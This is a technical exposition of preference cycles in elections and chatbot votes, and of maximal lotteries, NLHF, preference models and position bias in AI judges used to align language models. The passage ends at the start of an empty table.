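Real elections have fewer cycles than impartial culture predicts. A summary of 37 studies lists 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but this is probably too high, since researchers are more likely to write about elections with cycles. An analysis of 883 three-candidate contests from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society, each contest with 350 to 1,957 voters, found cycles in 0.7%. The same approach gave 0.4% on American election surveys from 1970 to 2004. A database of 189 ranked US elections between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Another occurred in a 2022 school-board race in Oakland, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322.

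In online polls, cycles are less common when more people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, analysed 10,354 nonpolitical polls from the site. Cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. We would expect such a fall if most cycles in small polls came from chance, though small polls may also differ from large ones in other ways.

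Developers who collect one to nine labels per pair use smaller panels than even the smallest of these polls, so they should expect many cycles and not read much into them. It is less clear whether larger panels would bring the rate down to 1%. Voters often judge candidates largely on a left–right scale, which makes cycles less likely, whereas people judging an essay may each weigh accuracy, tone, length and humour differently.

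### Cycles in judgments of chatbots

The largest set of human judgments on language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Researchers usually pool these votes by model, so they can test only whether models beat one another in a cycle.

Analyses of Arena votes have found little sign of cycles among the top models. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats every other selected model in an early set of Arena votes and so is a Condorcet winner, although the votes violate stricter forms of transitivity. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models and reported a cycle among three small open models, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. If the conversations were spread evenly, each pair of models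 would have about 174, including ties. A vote share based on 174 votes has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so a cycle with narrow majorities could easily arise by chance.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether apparent cycles could be due to noise. The test uses log odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) when a share p of voters prefers one model to another. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds equal the difference between the two models' scores, so they add up to zero around any loop of models. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder, the cyclic component, then measured the remainder's share of the vote-weighted sum of squares.

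Xing started with 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, dropped the ties (31% of the total), and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic component was 4.2%. Since noise alone produces some cyclic component, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 new datasets with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic component averaged 2.5% in the simulated datasets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

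The excess is fairly robust to the minimum number of votes per pair, with p = 0.046 at a threshold of 50 and 0.008 at 200. It weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, and is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are included. The excess is also small: after correcting for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, compared with about 0.08 bits in Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle.

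More importantly, the log odds around a loop can have a nonzero sum without a Condorcet cycle. Xing gives an example with majorities of about 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 88% for b over c. Every majority fits the order a, b, c, yet the log odds don't cancel, and the best Bradley–Terry fit puts b above a. Xing attributes such misfits to people paying more attention to some comparisons than to others, so that a large but hard-to-spot difference can look like a near tie. In Xing's model, uneven attention alone can't produce a majority cycle, because it changes the size of each majority but not its direction. A cycle needs something else, such as a bias towards a familiar format on some pairs.

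*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports another misfit of this kind in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, perhaps because the versions differ in only a few details and voters focus on those. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The same pattern would keep log odds from summing to zero around loops, so it may account for some of Xing's excess.

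Results about models also don't carry over directly to answers. Suppose everyone ranks the answers to each prompt the same way, but model A is best at code, B at poetry and C at medical questions, with second and third places arranged as in Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings. The votes pooled across prompts then form a cycle among the models, though no prompt has a cycle among its answers. Pooling can also hide cycles among answers if they run in different directions on different prompts.

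Datasets that compare answers to the same prompt can rarely be used to test whether human judgments are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but checks transitivity only in AI judges. More than 90% of the human preferences must come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, in which one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Preferences derived from scores can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do.

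Other datasets contain deliberately constructed cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cyclic test sets of 216 to 363 items by switching criteria between comparisons, for example from honesty to helpfulness. These sets can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often human majorities form one. Some developers instead try to remove cycles from their data. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles contradicting a reward model its developers trust. The paper attributes cycles to near ties, to subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and to conflicts between groups of annotators. Of these, only near ties are noise, so such cleaning can remove real disagreement along with errors.

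### What a direct test would need

To test whether majorities form a cycle over a, b and c, a researcher has to collect many independent labels on all three pairs from people drawn from the population of interest. The natural test is to check whether each of the three majorities is statistically significant on its own. Two clear majorities and one near tie are not enough, because the population's majority on the nearly tied pair may go the other way, in which case there is no cycle.

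Testing for a cycle takes more labels than developers normally buy. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real cycle at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 80 labels per pair of answers if each majority is 2 to 1, and about 960 per pair if each is 55 to 45. Ten answers contain 120 triples, and with noisy labels some of them will look cyclic by chance, so anyone who finds a cycle by searching many triples should confirm it on new labels.

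To estimate how common cycles are, the researcher would also have to choose prompts and answers without favoring those likely to produce cycles. Contentious political questions would probably give a higher rate than everyday requests, and the rate for one kind of prompt would not apply to the other.

Having the same people judge all three pairs helps to identify the cause of a cycle. If each person's judgments are consistent and the majorities still form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between people. The limit that Regenwetter and co-authors used for individuals also applies here. If everyone is consistent, the three vote shares around the cycle add up to at most 2. The two-thirds majorities among Ana, Bob and Carla add up to exactly 2. Three majorities of 75% would exceed the limit, which would mean that some people's own judgments are cyclic. Random slips can't explain a sum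 above 2 in a large sample, because they move every share towards one half.

Repeating the comparisons with the same people then separates slips from stable individual cycles. The repeats should be days apart so that people don't remember their earlier answers. But preferences can change in that time. In the 22-person lottery experiment, 14 participants showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study.

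## Choosing the target: the maximal lottery

Without a KL penalty, the target of NLHF is a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. It is also called the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. Any flaw in the maximal lottery is therefore a flaw in NLHF, even with a perfect preference model and perfect training.

### A game between two mixtures

Suppose two players each choose an answer to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. A randomly drawn person compares the two answers. The player whose answer wins gains one point, and the other player loses one. If the players choose y and y′, the first player's average gain is the margin of y over y′, written M(y, y′). The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and it is symmetric because swapping the answers only changes the sign of the margin.

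If the players choose at random, with probabilities p and q, the first player's average gain is

$$p^\top M q = \sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y')$$

and p wins a share ½ + ½ pᵀMq of the comparisons. The mixture p is a maximal lottery if pᵀMq is at least zero for every q. It is enough to check p against each single answer, because its result against a mixture is an average of its results against the answers in that mixture.

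A maximal lottery always exists, even when the margins contain cycles. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, by which every finite zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a mixture that gains at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player's average gain to at most v. In a symmetric game the players could trade places, so v = −v = 0. The first player's mixture therefore gains at least zero on average against any opponent, which makes it a maximal lottery.

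To find the mixture, we need probabilities p(y) that are non-negative, add up to one, and satisfy

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } z.$$

These conditions are linear in p, so linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) finds a solution quickly, even for hundreds of answers. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so NLHF uses training to approach the mixture.

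The maximal lottery is almost always unique. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a proof that it is unique whenever the number of voters is odd. Ties can produce more than one. If people split evenly between two answers, every mixture of the two is maximal. The KL penalty removes this ambiguity because the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

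### A worked cycle

Suppose people prefer a to b by 60 to 40, b to c by 70 to 30, and c to a by 55 to 45. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. For the mixture to tie with a, its loss from giving b must equal its gain from giving c, so 0.2 p(b) = 0.1 p(c), and c needs twice the weight of b. To tie with b, it needs 0.2 p(a) = 0.4 p(c), so a needs twice the weight of c. The weights are 4/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 2/7 for c. In any cycle of three, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

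| Opponent | Gain or loss from a (4/7) | From b (1/7) | From c (2/7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | −0.2 × 1/7 | +0.1 × 2/7 | 0 |
| always b | +0.2 × 4/7 | 0 | −0.4 × 2/7 | 0 |
| always c | −0.1 × 4/7 | +0.4 × 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

Each answer ties with the mixture, and so does any combination of them.

These weights don't measure popularity. Answer b has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 55%, compared with 52.5% for a and 42.5% for c. A Bradley–Terry fit would therefore rank b first, but the maximal lottery gives b the smallest share. If support for b over c rises from 70% to 80%, b's share falls from 1/7 to 1/9 and a's rises from 4/7 to 2/3, although nobody has changed their mind about a. The shares depend on people's stated preferences in a way those people would probably not expect.

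The mixture also tends to include few alternatives. Brandt and Seedig simulated elections with up to 30 alternatives under several assumptions about voters, and Brandl and colleagues report that the maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average.

### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras first proposed the idea in 1965. That version used only the direction of each majority, so every win counted the same, and each answer in the cycle above would get a probability of one third. Fishburn (1984) developed the idea independently and in more detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, allowing the payoff to depend on the size of the majority, and showed that the procedure never selects an alternative when there is another that everyone prefers to it. Political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer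 scientists each rediscovered maximal lotteries or a variant of them between 1992 and 2010.

Machine learning researchers came to the idea through dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one wins. Much of the earlier work assumed that some option was a Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues considered this assumption often unrealistic. They studied policies that choose an option after seeing some context. Their target was a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner.

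According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues were the first to apply this target to reinforcement learning from preferences, in 2023, and Munos and colleagues then studied a version with a KL penalty, which became NLHF. In 2024, Swamy and colleagues took the same target explicitly from voting theory, citing Kreweras and Fishburn. In 2025, Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that NLHF and several of its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

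### Merging electorates and adding variants

If one answer beats every other, the only maximal lottery gives that answer every time, because any other mixture would lose to it. In the earlier example with five voters, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is on the list, whereas a reward model switches to red when green is added. Brandl and colleagues also note that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences when there is a Condorcet winner. Under the Borda count, the three blue supporters could gain by misreporting theirs.

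Adding an exact duplicate of one answer doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If a developer adds a copy of answer a to the worked cycle, with the same margins against b and c and an even split against a, then a and its copy share the original 4/7, and b and c keep their 1/7 and 2/7.

The strongest theoretical support for maximal lotteries comes from a theorem about two requirements. One is population-consistency, which requires that if two groups of voters each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because merging groups averages their margins. If pᵀM₁ and pᵀM₂ have no negative entries, neither does any weighted average of them. Swamy and colleagues consider population-consistency especially important for developers who reuse preference datasets.

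Composition-consistency concerns variants of an answer, which are answers that appear next to each other in everyone's ranking. Adding variants must not change the probability of the other answers, and the rule must divide the variants' total probability in the proportions it would choose if only the variants were available.

An example with six people illustrates the second part. Three rank a first, then b, then b′. The other three rank a last, and one of them prefers b to b′ while two prefer b′ to b. Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and picks that person's favourite, picks a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and b′ with probability 1/3. But four of the six people prefer b to b′, so if only those two were available, random dictatorship would pick b twice as often as b′. Composition-consistency therefore requires a probability of 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. Random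 dictatorship fails because it ignores how a's supporters rank b and b′.

Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both requirements. Their theorem covers rules that take the share of voters holding each strict ranking and return a non-empty, convex set of lotteries, for any finite set of alternatives drawn from an infinite supply. The rule must also be continuous, choose the option all voters prefer when there are only two, and return a single lottery for some voter shares arbitrarily close to any given ones. They also proved that no rule of this kind can satisfy both requirements if it returns only a set of winners, without setting their probabilities.

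*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters and weakens the continuity condition. It replaces the last condition with the requirement that, whenever several lotteries are acceptable, adding some single voter leaves only one. Without this requirement, a rule that accepts every lottery would also qualify. The paper also requires that copying the whole electorate not change which lotteries are acceptable, but whether the theorem needs this is still an open question.

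The theorem requires an infinite supply of alternatives. With a finite supply of at least five, other rules also satisfy both requirements, though any lottery they produce is still approximately maximal. A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible answers, but there are so many that this seems a minor objection to using the theorem.

A more serious objection is that composition-consistency may be too strong a requirement. With two answers, it and population-consistency together force simple majority rule, so 51% of people determine the answer every time. Random dictatorship would give the minority's answer 49% of the time. It satisfies population-consistency and the part of composition-consistency about not changing the other answers' probabilities. It fails the requirement on how to divide probability among variants, but someone who wants a model to reflect disagreement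 could reasonably give that requirement up.

### Arrow's conditions applied to lotteries

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, any rule that combines individual rankings into a collective ranking and meets two modest conditions must follow one person's ranking. The collective ranking must respect unanimous preferences, and its order of any two alternatives must depend only on how people rank those two. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) avoids this result by comparing lotteries instead of single alternatives and by allowing the collective preference to be cyclic.

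The theorem assumes that preferences between lotteries are continuous (small changes in the probabilities don't reverse a strict preference), convex (someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r) and symmetric in a technical sense. There must be at least five alternatives, and the set of preferences people might hold must be rich. For example, it must treat all alternatives alike and include the reverse of every preference in it. Under these assumptions, only one rule for combining preferences meets Arrow's conditions and treats all people equally. That rule compares two lotteries by their average margin, and the maximal lotteries are the ones that no other lottery beats.

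The theorem also restricts what individuals may prefer. Each person must prefer the lottery that is more likely to produce the better alternative when one draw from each is compared. Someone who ranks a over b over c must then be indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. Suppose a is correct medical advice, b is vague advice and c is dangerous advice. Most people would surely prefer vague advice to a coin toss between correct and dangerous advice, but the theorem rules out that preference. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments, including those of Butler and Pogrebna, in which people chose the lottery more likely to win, but the experiments used small money prizes.

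Arrow's independence condition is also weaker here than it may sound, because it allows a third answer to change the probabilities of the other two. With only a and b available, the maximal lottery always picks a, since 60% of people prefer it. Adding c leaves the collective preference for a over b unchanged, as the condition requires, but the lottery now picks b 1/7 of the time. Removing an answer with zero probability, however, never changes the result.

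### Small changes with large effects

In the worked cycle, 55% of people prefer c to a. Suppose this majority shrinks while the others stay the same. If the margin of c over a is ε, the shares of a, b and c are in the ratio 0.4 : ε : 0.2. As ε approaches zero, a's share approaches 2/3, c's approaches 1/3 and b's approaches zero. Once a narrow majority prefers a to c, a is a Condorcet winner and its share is 1, so a few people changing their minds makes a's share jump from 2/3 to 1. At an exact tie, any mixture of a and c that gives a at least 2/3 is maximal.

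Sampling error can easily cause such a jump. Even with 101 labels per pair and a true split of 55 to 45, a beats both b and c in about 15% of samples. A developer who computed the maximal lottery from such a sample would drop c, although its true share is 2/7.

The jump changes the probabilities much more than the win rate. If a leads c by a margin of 0.01, the old mixture of 2/3 a and 1/3 c still wins 49.8% of its comparisons against a, so on average people would hardly notice the change. But the model's answers become less varied, because c, which made up a third of them, disappears.

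Near-duplicates can have the same effect, despite the guarantee for exact duplicates. Suppose c beats a by only 50.5 to 49.5, which gives c about 33% of the probability. The developer then adds a′, a slightly better wording of a, which beats a by 51 to 49, c by 50.5 to 49.5 and b by 60 to 40. This makes a′ a Condorcet winner, so c's probability falls to zero. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

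A small change in who is asked can also change the maximal lottery a lot. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20. If 49% of the users speak English, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each and model 2 with probability 1%. If 51% do, it always picks model 1, even for Spanish speakers, 80% of whom would rather have model 3.

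### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the mixture that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible populations. Let M⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the margins within group k, and let w be the groups' shares of the population. A robust lottery solves

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{w \in W}\ \min_{q}\ p^\top \Big(\sum_k w_k M^{(k)}\Big)\, q$$

where W contains every set of shares that differs from the observed one by moving at most a fraction ρ of the population between groups. With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 it protects every group separately. A linear program still finds the solution.

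For the two language groups with ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time, model 2 one third, and model 3 never. It wins at least 40% of comparisons within each group against any rival, and no other mixture guarantees more. Always picking model 1 would guarantee only 20%. Model 2 gets a third of the probability because it protects the mixture against model 3, even though both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 by 80 to 20. The robust lottery therefore doesn't divide probability between the groups' favourites.

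Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouping voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. As ρ rose, the win rate on held-out votes improved for the worst-off group and fell modestly for the best-off one. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes shrank from roughly 6 percentage points to 2. The trade-off was similar on HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' ethnic group.

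The developer has to decide which groups to protect, and a minority that isn't one of those groups gets no protection. In the LMArena data, prompt language was the only group identifier. Robust lotteries also lose population-consistency when there are three or more alternatives. They keep a guarantee about duplicates, but it covers only added variants that do no better than the original against any opponent. It wouldn't cover the reworded answer a′, which does better than a against c. These experiments tested only the choice among finished models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a single model towards a robust lottery.

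### Other payoffs and the Smith set

The game can use payoffs other than margins. A developer could apply some function Ψ to the share of people who prefer the first answer and use the result as the payoff. This table shows how four choices of Ψ affect the worked cycle.

| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Margin | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Log-odds | 58% | 14% | 28% |
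| Cube of the margin | 88% | 1% | 11% |

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows which choices of Ψ preserve the maximal lottery's main properties, assuming no exact ties. The game picks a Condorcet winner whenever there is one exactly when Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) for every t below ½ and at least Ψ(½) for every t above ½. If Ψ meets this condition and is continuous at ½, the solution is always a mixture when there is no Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is at least 2Ψ(½) for every t.

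A stricter condition concerns the Smith set, the smallest group of answers each of which beats every answer outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the whole Smith set. For functions continuous at ½, Shi and colleagues prove that the solution stays inside the Smith set if and only if

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

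These conditions are enough to keep every solution inside the Smith set. Subtracting Ψ(½) from every payoff makes a tie worth zero. By the equation, one side's gain is then the other's loss, so any mixture ties with itself. Suppose a solution gives some probability to answers outside the Smith set. If it also uses answers inside the set, a rival can use only those, in the same proportions. The part of the solution inside the set ties with this rival and the part outside loses to it, so the solution loses overall. If the solution has no answers inside the set, any Smith-set answer beats it. An equilibrium mixture cannot lose to any rival, so neither case is possible.

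The square of the share, Ψ(t) = t², meets the conditions for Condorcet winners and for mixtures but not the equation. For example, suppose there are two cycles of three answers. Within each cycle, each answer beats the next by 90 to 10, and every answer in the first cycle beats every answer in the second by 51 to 49. The Smith set is the first cycle, and the maximal lottery gives each of its answers a probability of one third. Squaring the shares gives large wins too much weight, so the solution puts about 45% of its probability on the second cycle.

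The log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) meet both conditions, because swapping the two answers only changes the sign, and the log-odds are negative when t is below ½. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are differences in score, so the best strategy is to maximise the score, as in standard RLHF. When preferences are cyclic, the game still has a solution inside the Smith set. The log-odds are infinite when everyone agrees, so a developer would need to cap them. Unlike margins, log-odds also don't average when two populations merge, so the argument for population-consistency no longer applies.

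A maximal lottery stays inside the Smith set but may give some of its members zero probability. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates choosing between four budget proposals, where A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The fourth proposal, D, loses to A and to C by 90 to 10 but beats B by 55 to 45, which puts it in the Smith set. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C 2/3, and D zero.

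The conditions on Ψ also show what a learned preference model has to get right. For the solution to be the Condorcet winner, the model needs only to predict the correct majority on each pair and an even split when it compares an answer with itself. For the solution to stay inside the Smith set, the model's estimates for the two orders of each pair must also add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in practical use don't guarantee this.

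## Learning a model of pairwise preferences

The maximal lottery depends on the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in every pair of answers. No developer can poll people on every pair, so NLHF estimates these shares with a preference model, written P̂(y ≻ y′ | x). Errors in the estimates become errors in the game's payoffs. The preference model is usually a network that reads both answers together, but a developer can also ask an existing language model to judge them, or turn each answer into a vector and compare the vectors.

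### Networks that read both answers

Munos and colleagues started from a language model and gave it a text, two summaries of it, and an instruction to pick the better summary. A logistic curve turns one number from the model's output into a probability. They then trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\big]$$

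where y_w is the chosen summary and y_l the rejected one. A reward model has the same loss, except that its probability must come from a difference between two scores.

On test comparisons with high-confidence labels, the preference model peaked at about 78% accuracy, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. The gain is small and may not come from the model's ability to represent cycles, since a network that reads two summaries together can also check one against the other. Accuracy is also a weak test because it measures only whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 50%, while the maximal lottery depends on the size of each majority. Even the correct side can be hard to predict when a majority is narrow. In the worked cycle from the previous section, predicting the wrong side for the narrowest majority would replace the mixture with a single answer.

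Preference models can be much smaller than the policies they are used to train. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters using PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion. PairRM's log-odds for a over b and for b over c need not add up to its log-odds for a over c, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it models general preferences. PairRM can express such preferences, but the log-odds of almost any network with two inputs would fail to add up, even if the people who labelled its training data had no cyclic preferences.

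### Prompted judges

A developer can skip the training and ask a language model which answer is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, got a probability from such a judge by comparing how likely it was to name each answer as the winner. This probability measures the judge's confidence in its verdict, which need not match the share of people who would agree. If 60% of people prefer a, the judge may still put the probability that a is better at 95%. Munos and colleagues suggest using a prompted model only as a starting point and then training it on human comparisons.

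### A vector for each answer

Yifan Zhang and co-authors designed the general preference model, described in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, to represent cycles without having to read every pair of answers. A language model reads each answer once, together with the prompt, and outputs a vector. In two dimensions, write answer i's vector as (u_i, w_i). The log-odds that people prefer answer i to answer j are then

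$$s(i \succ j) = u_i w_j - w_i u_j = \ell_i\,\ell_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where ℓ is a vector's length and θ its angle. This product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two answers only changes its sign. Answer i beats answer j when j's vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle. These vectors reproduce the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla:

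| Colour | Angle | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0° | 0.89 | 0 |
| blue | 120° | −0.45 | 0.77 |
| green | 240° | −0.45 | −0.77 |

For red over blue, the product is 0.89 × 0.77 − 0 × (−0.45), or about 0.69. The logistic curve turns this into a probability of 67%, which matches the 2-to-1 vote. Blue over green and green over red give the same number. If w is 1 for every answer, the product becomes u_i − u_j, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

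Two dimensions can't represent every pattern of preferences. In an earlier example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them. The fourth can beat all three only if their vectors lie within the same half-turn, but the vectors of a cycle always spread over more than half a turn. Four dimensions can represent any preferences among four answers. In general, for an even number of answers, the model needs at most as many dimensions as there are answers, and it adds up one product for each pair of dimensions. The paper tested versions with two to eight dimensions, far fewer than the number of answers a language model can give.

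On test sets of constructed cycles, the general preference model predicted every comparison correctly, while reward models got between 50% and 63% right. A reward model ranks the responses, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. If the tests include all three, the highest possible score for a reward model is 67%. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit, though the paper likens the reward models to random guessing.

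The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. The best version of the model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a language model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with one of 8 billion. RewardBench tests each pair separately, so these gains don't show that the model learned any cycles in human preferences.

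Zhang and co-authors then trained policies with both kinds of model, using two training methods and two model sizes. After three rounds, the policies trained with the general preference model had higher win rates in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4 percentage points, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. But they also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for the judge's bias towards length, their win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

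### How many calls each option needs

To compare K answers with one another, a developer needs this many calls to the model:

| Option | Calls | K = 5 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | K | 5 | 64 |
| General preference model | K | 5 | 64 |
| Pair network or prompted judge, one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 10 | 2,016 |
| Pair network or prompted judge, both orders | K(K − 1) | 20 | 4,032 |

Once the vectors are computed, comparing them takes almost no compute. This matters most when a method uses every pair. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and averaged each answer's win rate over all five, which takes little compute with a model as small as PairRM but not with a large judge that writes out its reasoning. Munos and colleagues sampled only two answers at a time, so they needed one call per prompt.

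### Whether the sampled answers matter

A reward model can rank red above blue or blue above red depending on how many green answers the developer happened to sample. Munos and colleagues argue that a perfect preference model doesn't have this problem. Suppose a share p of people prefer one answer to another, and the model estimates q. The average loss on that pair is

$$-\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

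which is lowest at q = p. Sampling the pair more often gives this loss more weight but doesn't move its minimum. In the example with five voters, the estimate for red over blue therefore stays at 40% however many green answers the developer adds.

The argument requires unlimited data, some chance of sampling every pair, and a model that can fit each pair without fitting another worse. A general preference model with two dimensions fails the last condition for the four-answer example above. It has to misfit some pairs, and which ones depends on how often each appears, just as with a reward model. Even a perfect preference model depends on which people the developer asked.

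Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with finite data, the estimates are better where the developer has collected more comparisons. They still expect preference models to depend less on the sampled answers than reward models do, so a developer could keep the same preference model through several rounds of training and add new comparisons to it. This seems reasonable if the new comparisons cover the answers the policy has started to give. Otherwise, training can move the policy towards answers that the preference model overrates because its training data contained few like them. Munos and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly by the model's better accuracy near the reference policy.

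### Antisymmetry and position bias

If 60% of people prefer a to b, then 40% prefer b to a. A preference model should respect this whichever answer it reads first:

$$\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) + \hat P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$$

A preference model is antisymmetric if swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the log-odds. The general preference model has this property by construction. A network that reads the answers one after the other usually doesn't, because a typical language model processes the second answer using the first but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* the output remains highly asymmetric.

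Prompted judges often change their verdict when the answers swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all cut to similar relative lengths. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on answers containing advertisements, the average error rate under swapping was 31%.

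Recent models differ widely in position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude-Haiku-4.5 compared the same two options in both orders, it picked whichever came second both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one case. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Averaging the two orders restores antisymmetry:

$$\bar P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\big[\hat P(y \succ y') + 1 - \hat P(y' \succ y)\big]$$

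If a model's predicted probability that a is preferred to b is 70% when a comes first and 50% when b comes first, the average is 60% for a and 40% for b. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same result on average with half the calls, but more noise.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose people prefer answer a by 60 to 40, and coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. The model gives answer a 92% when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, which averages to 54%. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 60%. If a judge always picks the first answer, every pair averages to 50%, and no averaging method can recover the preference.

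Without antisymmetry, the game can produce a mixture even when people's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, and the judge adds 10 percentage points to whichever comes first. When both answers are identical, position is all there is to go on, and the judge picks the first 90% of the time. The first player's payoffs are:

| First answer | Second answer is a | Second answer is b |
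|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 70% |
| b | 50% | 90% |

The first player gets the best guaranteed result by giving a two thirds of the time and b one third. After averaging, identical answers tie, a beats b by 60 to 40, and the equilibrium gives a every time. The problem comes from the bias being stronger for some pairs than for others. Adding the same 10 points to all four entries would not have changed the best strategy. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges are most inconsistent on close pairs, and a policy that competes against itself produces many of those.

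Without antisymmetry, the equilibrium can also include responses outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues warned of this problem for preference models including PairRM and the one used by Munos and colleagues.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Antisymmetry doesn't rule out cycles, and AI judges produce them when comparing real answers. This table gives the share of triples whose verdicts form a cycle.

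| Study | Judge | Answers | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
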